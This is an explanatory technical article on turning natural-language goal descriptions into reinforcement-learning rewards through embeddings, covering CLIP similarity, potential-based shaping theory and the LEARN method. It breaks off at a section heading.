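# Using Language Embeddings to Derive Continuous Progress Rewards from Natural-Language Task Descriptions

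## Background on rewards and embeddings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number, and somebody has to decide how to compute it. Some methods compute it from language. A person describes the finished task in writing, and a neural network turns that text into a vector. A second network (or the same one) turns the agent's experience into another vector. The similarity of the two vectors serves as a progress signal, a number computed during the task that should rise as the task nears completion.

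### States, actions and returns

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026), a system of this kind for robots, pairs a simulated cabinet with the goal text "The cabinet drawer is fully open". A robot arm might start in front of that cabinet with the drawer closed.

At each time step t the robot is in a state Sₜ, which covers the position of its joints and of the drawer. It takes an action Aₜ, say a small movement of the gripper. The environment then moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁ and returns a reward Rₜ₊₁. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, and one attempt at the task, up to success or a time limit, is an episode. The agent's aim, in the standard form that Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out, is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

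Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot gets a single reward of 1 when the drawer is open. If that reward arrives at step 50, the return from the start is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. If it arrives at step 100, the return is about 0.37. A policy that opens the drawer sooner therefore gets a higher return, even without an explicit reward for speed.

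The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Some learning algorithms estimate values and favour the actions with the best estimates. Others adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues use, is one of these.

### Sparse rewards and hand-written ones

The simplest reward for the drawer task is a sparse reward, which is 1 on completion and 0 at every other step. It takes almost no work to write. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) studies a similar task, opening a cabinet door, in ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The task is complete when the door has opened past 90% of its range and come to rest, and a line or two of simulator code can check both conditions.

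An untrained robot moves more or less at random. If random movement opens the drawer once in 100,000 episodes (an invented figure), the robot goes through about 100,000 episodes with zero reward before its first success. Until then, a policy that brings the gripper to the handle receives the same reward as one that moves it towards the ceiling, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring either.

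A little partial credit may not be enough to fix this. Mu and colleagues tried a "semi-sparse" reward, which equals the number of the stage the robot has reached (handle grasped, door open enough, door at rest). It brought only limited success within their training budget. A sparse reward is enough when random movement finds a solution often enough. The researchers removed all single-door cabinets from the study because a robot can open them by kicking the side of the door, which agents readily learn to do from a sparse reward.

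The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives the agent a reward value at every step. The ManiSkill developers wrote one by hand for the cabinet door, which Mu and colleagues reprint. It has more than 100 lines of code and over 20 adjustable numbers, and it took them more than a month. It combines the distance from the fingers to the handle, the angle between the gripper and a set of suitable grasps, the door's speed and position, and a bonus for each stage.

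Such code is easy to get wrong. Until the door is open enough, the function rewards pulling it fast with up to 1.5 per step. After that, the door should come to rest, so the function drops this reward and penalizes movement. A robot pulling at full speed would therefore lose 1.5 as soon as it opened the door far enough. The developers add the 1.5 back at that point, on top of a stage bonus of 2, but someone had to notice the problem first. A few lines earlier, a developer asks in a comment whether one of the bounds is problematic.

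The month of work does produce an effective reward. Mu and colleagues treat the hand-written rewards as an upper bound on performance, and the rewards learned by their own method matched them on two of three groups of tasks. But a hand-written reward covers only one kind of task, and its code depends on the exact shape and position of the handle, which the simulator supplies and a camera does not. Zhang and colleagues add that a hand-written signal may capture only part of the behaviour its author intended, and so create unintended incentives. The goal itself can be described in six words, "The cabinet drawer is fully open."

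### Sentence encoders

To use those six words as a reward, a program must measure how well they fit what is happening, which it can do with embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a trained network assigns to a text or image, so that related inputs get nearby vectors. A sentence encoder is a network that does this for whole sentences.

Language networks do not automatically produce a single vector for a whole sentence. BERT, an influential one from 2018, outputs a vector for each piece of a word. Researchers averaged these vectors or used the output at a special position at the start, but Reimers and Gurevych pointed out in *Sentence-BERT* (2019) that nobody seemed to have evaluated whether the results were useful as sentence embeddings. They trained BERT further to produce such embeddings. Two copies of the network, with identical weights, process one sentence each, and a pooling step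 (an average, for instance) condenses each output into a single vector, u or v. A small classifier receives u, v and the element-by-element difference |u − v|, and predicts whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The two collections of sentence pairs used for this training contain about one million sentences, according to *DefSent* (2021). After training, only the encoder (BERT and the pooling step) is needed to produce embeddings.

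Other encoders learn from similarity scores directly. A small and popular example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2. According to Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2* page, it turns a sentence into 384 numbers and learned from over a billion sentence pairs. In the training procedure on Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* model card, a program computes the similarity of every possible pairing within a batch of sentence pairs, then adjusts the network so that true partners score higher than the rest. The training pairs therefore determine which sentences the model treats as related. By default, the model drops everything after the first 256 word pieces, so the end of a very long scene description has no effect on its embedding.

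### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of relatedness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the goal text has the embedding g = (3, 4), whose length is 5.

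- A description of the closed drawer has the embedding (4, 0). The dot product with g is 12, the lengths are 4 and 5, and the cosine is 12/20 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.
- A description of the half-open drawer has the embedding (4, 3). The dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

The score rises as the drawer opens, as a progress signal should. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) does not change its score, because the cosine depends only on direction. The vector (4, −3), at a right angle to g, scores 0, and (−3, −4), which points the opposite way from g, scores −1. When a program has already scaled all its vectors to length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, and many papers write it that way.

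### Comparing an image with a sentence

A robot observes camera images, but its goal is given as text. One way to compare them is to have another model caption each image, then compare the caption with the goal text. The other is to compare the image with the goal text directly, but this does not work if the image and text encoders were trained separately. Their vectors may have different numbers of entries, and nothing links a direction in one space to a direction in the other.

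CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that learn to link the two through training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained them on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied those images.

1. The encoders process a batch of N = 32,768 image–text pairs.
2. Two learned matrices, one per encoder, map the outputs into a shared space where all vectors have the same number of entries. The program scales each vector to length 1.
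3. The program computes the cosine of every image with every text. Of these N² scores, N belong to true pairs and N² − N, more than a billion, to false ones.
4. Training adjusts both encoders and both matrices to raise the true scores relative to the false ones.

For image i, the quantity that training reduces is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine of image i with text j, and τ is a learned number, the temperature, that sets how sharply differences in cosine count. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images. An image of an open drawer and the words "an open drawer" end up close together because millions of examples pushed matching images and texts into similar directions. There is no deeper reason why the comparison works.

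### What counts as a high score

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's image–text scores occupy a small part of that range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the cosine to grade image captions and reported values from roughly 0 to 0.4, none of them negative. The formula above suggests part of the reason. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100, and at that setting a lead of 0.1 in cosine multiplies a text's weight in the sum by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A true caption at 0.3 therefore far outweighs a false one at 0.2, and training does little more to push the true pair's cosine toward 1.

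Cosine similarities between two texts are higher than those between an image and a text, even with the same model. Two identical sentences score exactly 1, and Hessel and colleagues found many such cases in their Twitter data, where users had pasted the tweet's text as the image description. To make the two kinds of score roughly comparable, they multiplied the image–text cosines by 2.5. They warned that this factor holds only for the version of CLIP they used, ViT-B/32, and that larger versions might behave differently.

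A score of 0.35 indicates a strong match between a photograph and a sentence but a weak match between two sentences. A threshold of 0.7 that works for comparing captions with each other would be too high for comparing images with text. The scale doesn't affect how captions are ranked, since multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. It does matter in reinforcement learning when the score is combined with another reward, because their relative sizes determine which one dominates.

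### From similarity to reward

The basic recipe has three steps.

1. **Encode the task.** A text encoder turns the goal text into a vector, once. The text is often an end-state description, which states how the world looks when the task is done, as opposed to a command such as "open the drawer".
2. **Encode the experience.** At each step, or every so many steps, an encoder turns what has happened into a vector. The input can be a camera image, a record of the agent's actions, or a caption from a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text together and in this case writes text.
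3. **Turn similarity into reward.** The program computes the cosine of the two vectors and derives a payment from it.

The last step can be done in more than one way. Suppose CLIP gives four camera images of the drawer the scores in the top row below, which are invented but plausible.

| | Closed | One third open | Two thirds open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the goal text | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
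| Paid as the whole objective | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Paid as a test of success, threshold 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paid as a shaping reward, on changes only | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When the score is the whole objective, the agent's only reward is the similarity at each step. Klissarov and colleagues describe work that does this with unmodified CLIP. No one has to program a success check, but the score now defines the task, so any error in the score becomes an error in the goal. The narrow range of scores is also a problem here. Over 100 steps without discounting, a robot that keeps the drawer two thirds open collects a total reward of 26, while one that keeps it fully open collects 29. If the episode ends on success, the robot collects far more reward by leaving the drawer partly open than by finishing the task.

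When the similarity score is used to test for success, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. This automates the sparse reward, but learning is slow again. The method also depends heavily on the threshold. If it is too low, it produces false positives, rewarding behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. Klissarov and colleagues also describe an intermediate version, in which the reward equals the similarity score above the threshold and 0 below it. This removes some of the noise from imperfect embeddings.

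A shaping reward is added to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The robot still receives a reward of 1 when the drawer is open, and the similarity only helps it get there. Zhang and colleagues use their score in this way. A shaping reward can still distort the task, since a robot may get more reward by collecting it than by finishing. Rewarding changes in the score, as in the bottom row, removes much of that incentive, because a drawer left two thirds open yields no further reward. One exact version of this idea, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

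## How shaping rewards can speed learning without changing the goal

A shaping reward helps only if the policy it teaches also does well at the original task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

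The problem can occur with only three states. An agent starts in A and can move forward to B. From B, it can go back to A or forward to the goal C, where the episode ends and the agent receives a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. To speed up learning, a designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every forward move.

- **Finishing.** The first move earns 0.5 and the second earns 0.5 + 1, discounted once. The return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85.
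- **Looping between A and B forever.** Every other move earns 0.5. The return is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63.

The best policy under the combined reward never reaches C. Reducing the bonus below about 0.27 would fix this case, because reaching C would again give the highest return. But that limit depends on the task and the discount (at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.02), and in a task of realistic size a designer would more or less have to solve the task to find it.

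### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no such tuning. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s' then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount the agent uses. Moving to a state of clearly higher potential earns something, and moving back costs something. The bicycle reward lacked the cost.

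Let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 0.5 and 1. Because C ends the episode, its potential must count as 0 in the formula, for a reason explained below. The move from A to B then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. One round of the loop is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, and so is repeating it forever. Finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

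The cancellation is general. Over any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The γ in the formula gives both the same discount, so they cancel, and this telescoping sum reduces to its two end terms. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts there whatever it does. In an endless episode, the other term shrinks to zero with γⁿ, provided that the potential is bounded, as a cosine similarity always is.

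### Why the best action stays best

The same result holds action by action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ maxₐ' Q(s', a') ]

Here E is the average over the states s' that might follow. Klassen's derivation subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s') on the right:

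Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' ( Q(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]

The reward in this equation is now R + F, so it is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ where Q used to be. Shaping therefore lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the order of the actions cannot change. The agent's choice in B shows it:

| Action in B | Task reward only | With potential-based shaping | With 0.5 per forward move |
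|---|---|---|---|
| Forward to C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Back to A | 0.81 | 0.31 | 2.37 |

Potential-based shaping lowers both values by 0.5 and keeps the gap at 0.19, while the flat bonus reverses their order. The identity also holds for the values of any fixed policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it. This matters because training rarely ends at the exact optimum.

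### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward outside the potential-based form, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer can assume something further about the task. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) explain in a footnote to *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the form is necessary given no knowledge of how actions lead from state to state. Roughly, a bonus outside this form can add different amounts along two routes between the same states, so someone can construct a task in which the route with the larger bonus is worse by less than that difference.

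A bonus that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. In the three-state example, a flat bonus of 0.2 is of this kind and does no harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave an agent on a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the far corner, a bonus of 1 for every step right or down. Its performance got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop that kept earning the bonus. They then gave a cart-balancing agent 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction its pole leaned, and the damage was much smaller. A reward derived from a sentence has to serve whatever task the sentence describes, so its designer can seldom assume that such a bonus will be harmless.

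### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained precisely how shaping can help without changing the best policy, for algorithms such as Q-learning that keep a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state.

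One such learner starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. Another receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. If both go through the same experience, they make the same corrections. On the first move from A to B, the shaped learner compares 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 with its estimate of 0 and finds an error of 0.45. The other learner compares 0.9 × 0.5 with its estimate for A, also 0, and finds the same error. Wiewiora proved by induction that their corrections always match. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values, as nearly all the usual rules do, behaves identically for both learners.

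A potential is a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess reduces the exploration needed. Experience eventually overrides a bad one, but this can be slow. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if Q-values start too low, while optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment keep it polynomial.

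A neural network has no table in which to enter the guess, so the shaping reward is a practical way to supply it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) derives the corresponding result for methods like PPO, which train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of states. If the critic's estimate for each state s drops by exactly Φ(s), the errors that drive learning are the same with and without shaping. The match is exact only if the training code does not rescale the rewards. The paper's code does rescale them, as is common, so the result is approximate in its experiments.

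### Where an episode ends

Most robot training runs in episodes of limited length, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. In the three-state example, leaving the potential of C at 1 raises the value of finishing from 0.9 to 1.71. This is harmless when there is a single goal, but it can change which policy is best when an episode can end in more than one state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes a state with two exits, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the exits are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, leaving out the potential of the starting state, which both share. The wrong exit, the one with no reward, is therefore worth more whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount in use. Grześ had earlier suggested giving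 no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back to the states just before the exits. The solution is to set the potential to zero at whichever state the episode ends in. That state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that only pass through it.

Under this rule, the step that completes the task can earn less than the full reward. If the robot from the drawer example opens the drawer fully from a state whose similarity score, used as the potential, is 0.28, its last step earns 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The deduction only takes back the potential that the episode has built up, so it doesn't penalize success.

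When potentials are negative, the adjustment at the end of an episode is positive, even if the episode ends in failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents in a small grid game with a goal behind a line of lava. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned only about +0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, because it forfeits the task reward and the shaping total is the same whether or not the agent dies, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. Early in training, the potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava.

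Researchers disagree about what potential to give the state where an episode hits its time limit. Grześ treats that state as terminal and sets its potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep its ordinary potential and accept a small error, about 4% of the potential with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps. The state should keep its ordinary potential if the learning algorithm estimates future rewards beyond the cutoff, and have zero potential if the algorithm treats the cutoff as the end.

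### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the reward uses each potential as it stood when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

The telescoping argument still holds when the potential changes during learning, because each step subtracts the same value that the previous step added. However, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and Q-value initialization fails, because the initial Q-values cannot include later changes to the potential.

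They tested the result with deliberately useless potentials. An agent in a maze received −1 per step and +100 at the goal, and the shortest route took 41 steps. In one condition, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tends to reward moving away. Neither potential settled to fixed values. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

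*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this theorem to keep refining its potential throughout training. However, a table of Q-values in a small maze is an easier setting than a large network. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists as unresolved how a shaping reward's rate of change relates to the stability of the agent's learning.

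### Potentials that depend on the past

A potential can also depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Ng and colleagues studied a grid where the agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The agent's position alone does not show how far along it is, so they added the flags collected so far to the state and used a potential that rises as more are collected. The theorem then applies to the enlarged state.

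Embedding-based rewards need the same treatment when the score depends on earlier images. In Reward-Zero, Zhang and colleagues subtract a term for similarity to the episode's first frame, so the same view of a drawer can have different potentials in two episodes. The theorem's state is therefore the current view plus that first frame. The telescoping sum holds for every sequence of states, so it still holds if the agent's networks receive only the current view. But the critic then has to predict a quantity that depends on a frame it does not observe.

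The potential must not depend on the action the agent is about to choose, because the shift in Q-values would then differ between actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to avoid this restriction with a method that turns any bonus into a changing potential over states and actions. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a later proof that the method does not always preserve the best policy.

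Another safe conversion comes from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which starts from the observation that almost any stream of bonuses is already in potential form at every step except the last. As summarized in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the agent can therefore collect its bonuses as usual, and the program subtracts their total on the last step. The 2024 paper counts it as an advantage that most agents will struggle to discover that the bonuses cancel out. But for the same reason, an agent looping between A and B under a 100-step limit would receive 99 steps of bonuses and one correction, and with limited training it might never learn from the correction.

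### Scale and offset

All potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which ones help. In the first Q-learning update, when every entry still has its starting value Q₀, an action's estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The action then has a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. To help, the shaped reward must therefore be above this threshold for steps in the right direction and below it for all others.

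Even with a perfect potential, an agent can learn slowly if its starting values are poorly chosen. In one experiment on a 25 × 25 grid, Φ(s) was the true optimal value of each state, so the best action earned exactly 0 and every other action earned less. With starting values of 0, the agent learned quickly but took a while to settle, which changing the starting values by 0.01 fixed. With starting values of 1, every action it tried looked worse than those it had not tried, so it had to try them all repeatedly. With starting values of −1, whichever poor action it tried first looked good. The agent had not converged after 100,000 steps with starting values of either 1 or −1.

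All potentials should also lie between 0 and 1 if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give 0, and Q₀ is 0. Multiplying the potentials in the three-state example by 4 gives B a potential of 2. The step from B into the goal then has a shaped reward of 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent's first success lowers its estimate of the action that achieved it. The optimal action in B is unchanged and still better by 0.19, but the agent has to learn this despite misleading evidence from its first attempts.

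Adding the same constant, or offset, to the potential of every nonterminal state keeps the ranking of those states but changes the reward at each step. An offset of b/(γ − 1) adds b to the reward of every nonterminal step. Müller and Kudenko derive the value of b that cancels the mismatch between the task's per-step reward and the starting Q-values. They tested three starting values and two reward schemes in a grid world, and only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, although the potential was again a perfect guide.

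For similarity scores, the offset matters in practice. When potentials are positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s) earns a negative shaping reward. Suppose the drawer's CLIP score climbs evenly from 0.20 to 0.29 over 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. Each step gains 0.0009, but the break-even gain at a score of 0.20 is about 0.002, so every step earns a negative shaping reward. Standing still earns even less, so progress still ranks higher, but a learner whose value estimates start at zero will at first rate both as worse than actions it hasn't tried. Subtracting 0.20 from all the scores makes the shaping reward positive for nearly every step of progress.

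The offset cannot apply to terminal states, whose potential must stay at zero. As a result, in the grid with −1 per step, the matching offset made the nonterminal potentials so negative that any ending brought a large positive reward, including running out of time. Some runs converged very quickly, but others kept returning to the spot where an earlier episode had timed out.

Müller and Kudenko also tried offsets with deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, each step gives a reward of −1, and they used the car's speed as the potential. Only offsets of b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. On Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, shaping helped when b was zero or negative, but performance was close to zero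 with any positive b.

### Slow learning under a correct theorem

According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), the guarantee covers which policy is best in the end but not how quickly learning converges, and a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful states.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential affects learning speed in a lava game. The agent sees only a small square of cells around itself, and the line of lava has a single opening. The study compared two potentials, the straight-line distance to the goal and the length of the shortest passable path. Both were used in the exact potential-based form, so both give the same guarantee. Over ten runs per condition, the agent learned faster with the shortest-path potential, which leads it to the opening, than with the task reward alone. The straight-line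 potential, which ignores the lava, made no detectable difference to learning speed.

In a version with walls instead of lava and a smaller field of view, some runs got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even with the good shortest-path potential. The researchers suspected the sign problem, because their potentials were negative and turning on the spot therefore earned a small positive reward at every step. They shifted the potentials so that standing still earned a negative reward, but loops still occurred. An offset of the kind Müller and Kudenko recommend is thus worth trying, but the sign problem does not explain every failure.

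The agent's own experience isn't a dependable source of potentials either. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

### Paying the score itself, or only its increases

Many language-based rewards do not use the potential-based form at all. They use the same score Φ but pay it out differently, and then the theorem offers no protection. The three-state example shows what each rule does:

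| Extra reward for moving from s to s' | Looping between A and B | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 |
| The score, Φ(s') | 2.63 | 2.30 |
| Increases only, max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)) | 2.63 | 1.85 |
| The plain change, Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s), terminal potential 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Using the score itself as the reward makes looping better than finishing, just as it favoured leaving the drawer partly open. Rewarding only increases in the score has the same problem as the flat bonus of 0.5, because the agent gains reward when the score rises and loses none when it falls. Rewarding the plain change in score, whether up or down, is close to the safe form. It equals the potential-based reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'), a small reward for being in a high-scoring state. With γ = 0.99, this extra reward is 1% of the score per step, so it will often be harmless, but no theorem guarantees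 that it always will be.

Rewarding only increases in progress causes problems in practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that an agent in their game could earn about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which is of the same order as the discounted reward for reaching the goal. They trained 20 agents with this rule, and none learned the task.

A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids such loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which course of action looks best. Bonuses given at every step are worse because they can favour needlessly long episodes. In Reward-Zero, Zhang and colleagues let the base reward be either the score or its plain change, and add a completion bonus that grows when the score rises but does not shrink when it falls. The guarantee therefore does not cover their reward, even though they call the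 score a potential.

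## Matching instructions to action records and captions

Potential-based shaping accepts any function of the state as its potential, but someone has to supply that function. To derive the function from a sentence, a program needs a record of the agent's experience that it can compare with language. CLIP made such comparisons easy for images, but it appeared only in 2021. A 2019 method instead counted how often the agent pressed each button. A 2023 method described each step in words and compared the description with a goal.

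### Counting button presses

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and ropes, dodges skulls and collects keys. A typical instruction is "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The paper's network, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), estimates whether the agent's actions so far fit the instruction.

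LEARN receives an action-frequency vector, not the game screen. The vector has 18 entries, one for each action in the game, and each entry is the fraction of time steps on which the agent took that action. If the agent has pressed "down" three times, pressed "left" once and done nothing once, the vector contains 0.6 for "down", 0.2 for "left", 0.2 for doing nothing, and 15 zeros.

1. A few network layers encode the action-frequency vector.
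2. A language encoder turns the instruction into a second vector.
3. The network joins the two vectors end to end, and further layers output two probabilities, p_R that the actions and the instruction are related and p_U that they are unrelated.

The two encoders do not share a space, so the last layers learn the comparison from examples instead of computing a cosine.

The researchers tried three language encoders with different amounts of prior training. The first, InferSent, is a sentence encoder that outputs 4,096 numbers; they left it unchanged and trained only a layer that shrinks its output. The second starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 50 numbers each, and trains a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to combine them. The third uses the same kind of network but starts from random word vectors, so it learns English only from descriptions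 of the game. For each test task, the researchers used the encoder that had ranked best on the other 14 tasks.

To get those descriptions, they cut recordings of 20 human games into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write an instruction for each, three workers per clip. They threw out sets of answers that contained generic remarks ("Good game!") or hardly varied. That left 6,870 descriptions, some as rough as "ladder dwon and running this away". A positive training example pairs the action frequencies from a clip with the clip's own description. A negative example replaces either the description with one from another clip or the action frequencies with a random frequency vector.

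### From probabilities to a shaping reward

During reinforcement learning, LEARN's potential is φ = p_R − p_U, which lies between −1 and 1. At each step the agent receives γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁), where fₜ is the current action-frequency vector. LEARN multiplies this amount by a weight λ, which the researchers chose the same way they chose the encoder, and adds the result to the game's own reward. Suppose one more press of "down" raises p_R from 0.80 to 0.82. The potential rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and with γ = 0.99 the agent receives about 0.034 before scaling.

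This potential depends on the agent's past actions, so the state in the shaping theorem has to include them, much as the state in Ng and colleagues' grid had to include the collected flags. Goyal and colleagues prove in an appendix that a policy that is best for the original task stays best when the state also contains the action counts. Their proof leaves out the end of the episode, where the potential has to be zero, as Grześ had shown two years earlier.

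The researchers tested LEARN on 15 tasks. In each task, the agent starts at a fixed point and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. LEARN's training data did not include the test rooms. Three people described each task, and the researchers trained ten PPO agents per description for 500,000 steps each. With the language reward, an agent completed its task 1,529 times on average during training, compared with 903 times with the sparse reward alone. The paper reports a 60% gain, but these figures give 69%. Agents with the language reward reached 903 successes after only about 358,000 steps.

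Learning with language was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks, no different on three and slower on one. After training, the researchers ran each policy for another 10,000 steps without further learning. The policies trained with language succeeded significantly more often on eight tasks and about equally often on the other seven.

### What LEARN associated with each instruction

LEARN represents actions only as numbers from 0 to 17, so any link between the word "down" and the correct button has to come from the training clips. To check for such links, Goyal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between LEARN's prediction and the frequency of each action during training. The table shows some of these correlations.

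| Instruction | Left | Right | Down | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "climb down the ladder" | −0.55 | −0.61 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.28 | −0.31 | 0.36 | −0.26 |
| "move to the left and go under the skulls" | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| "Jump once then down" | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

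For the first instruction, pressing "down" hardly raises the score, but every other common action lowers it. The reward therefore narrows the agent's search almost entirely by discouraging those other actions.

The second and third instructions describe the same task, but the third omits the climb down the ladder at the end, so LEARN scored "down" as a sign of not following instructions. That description brought no significant gain, while the two that mentioned the ladder did. An incomplete instruction can discourage an action that the task requires, even when the network interprets the sentence correctly.

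The last two belong to the task on which language slowed learning. "Jump once then down" is nearly unrelated to the jump button and strongly related to "left". The researchers suspect this is because players usually jump while moving sideways, and people write "jump" for a jump in any direction. In a separate test on another task, the language reward still helped after they added considerable random noise to the potential. Random errors tend to average out over many steps, whereas a wrong association between a word and a button pushes the agent the same way every time.

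### What an action count cannot see

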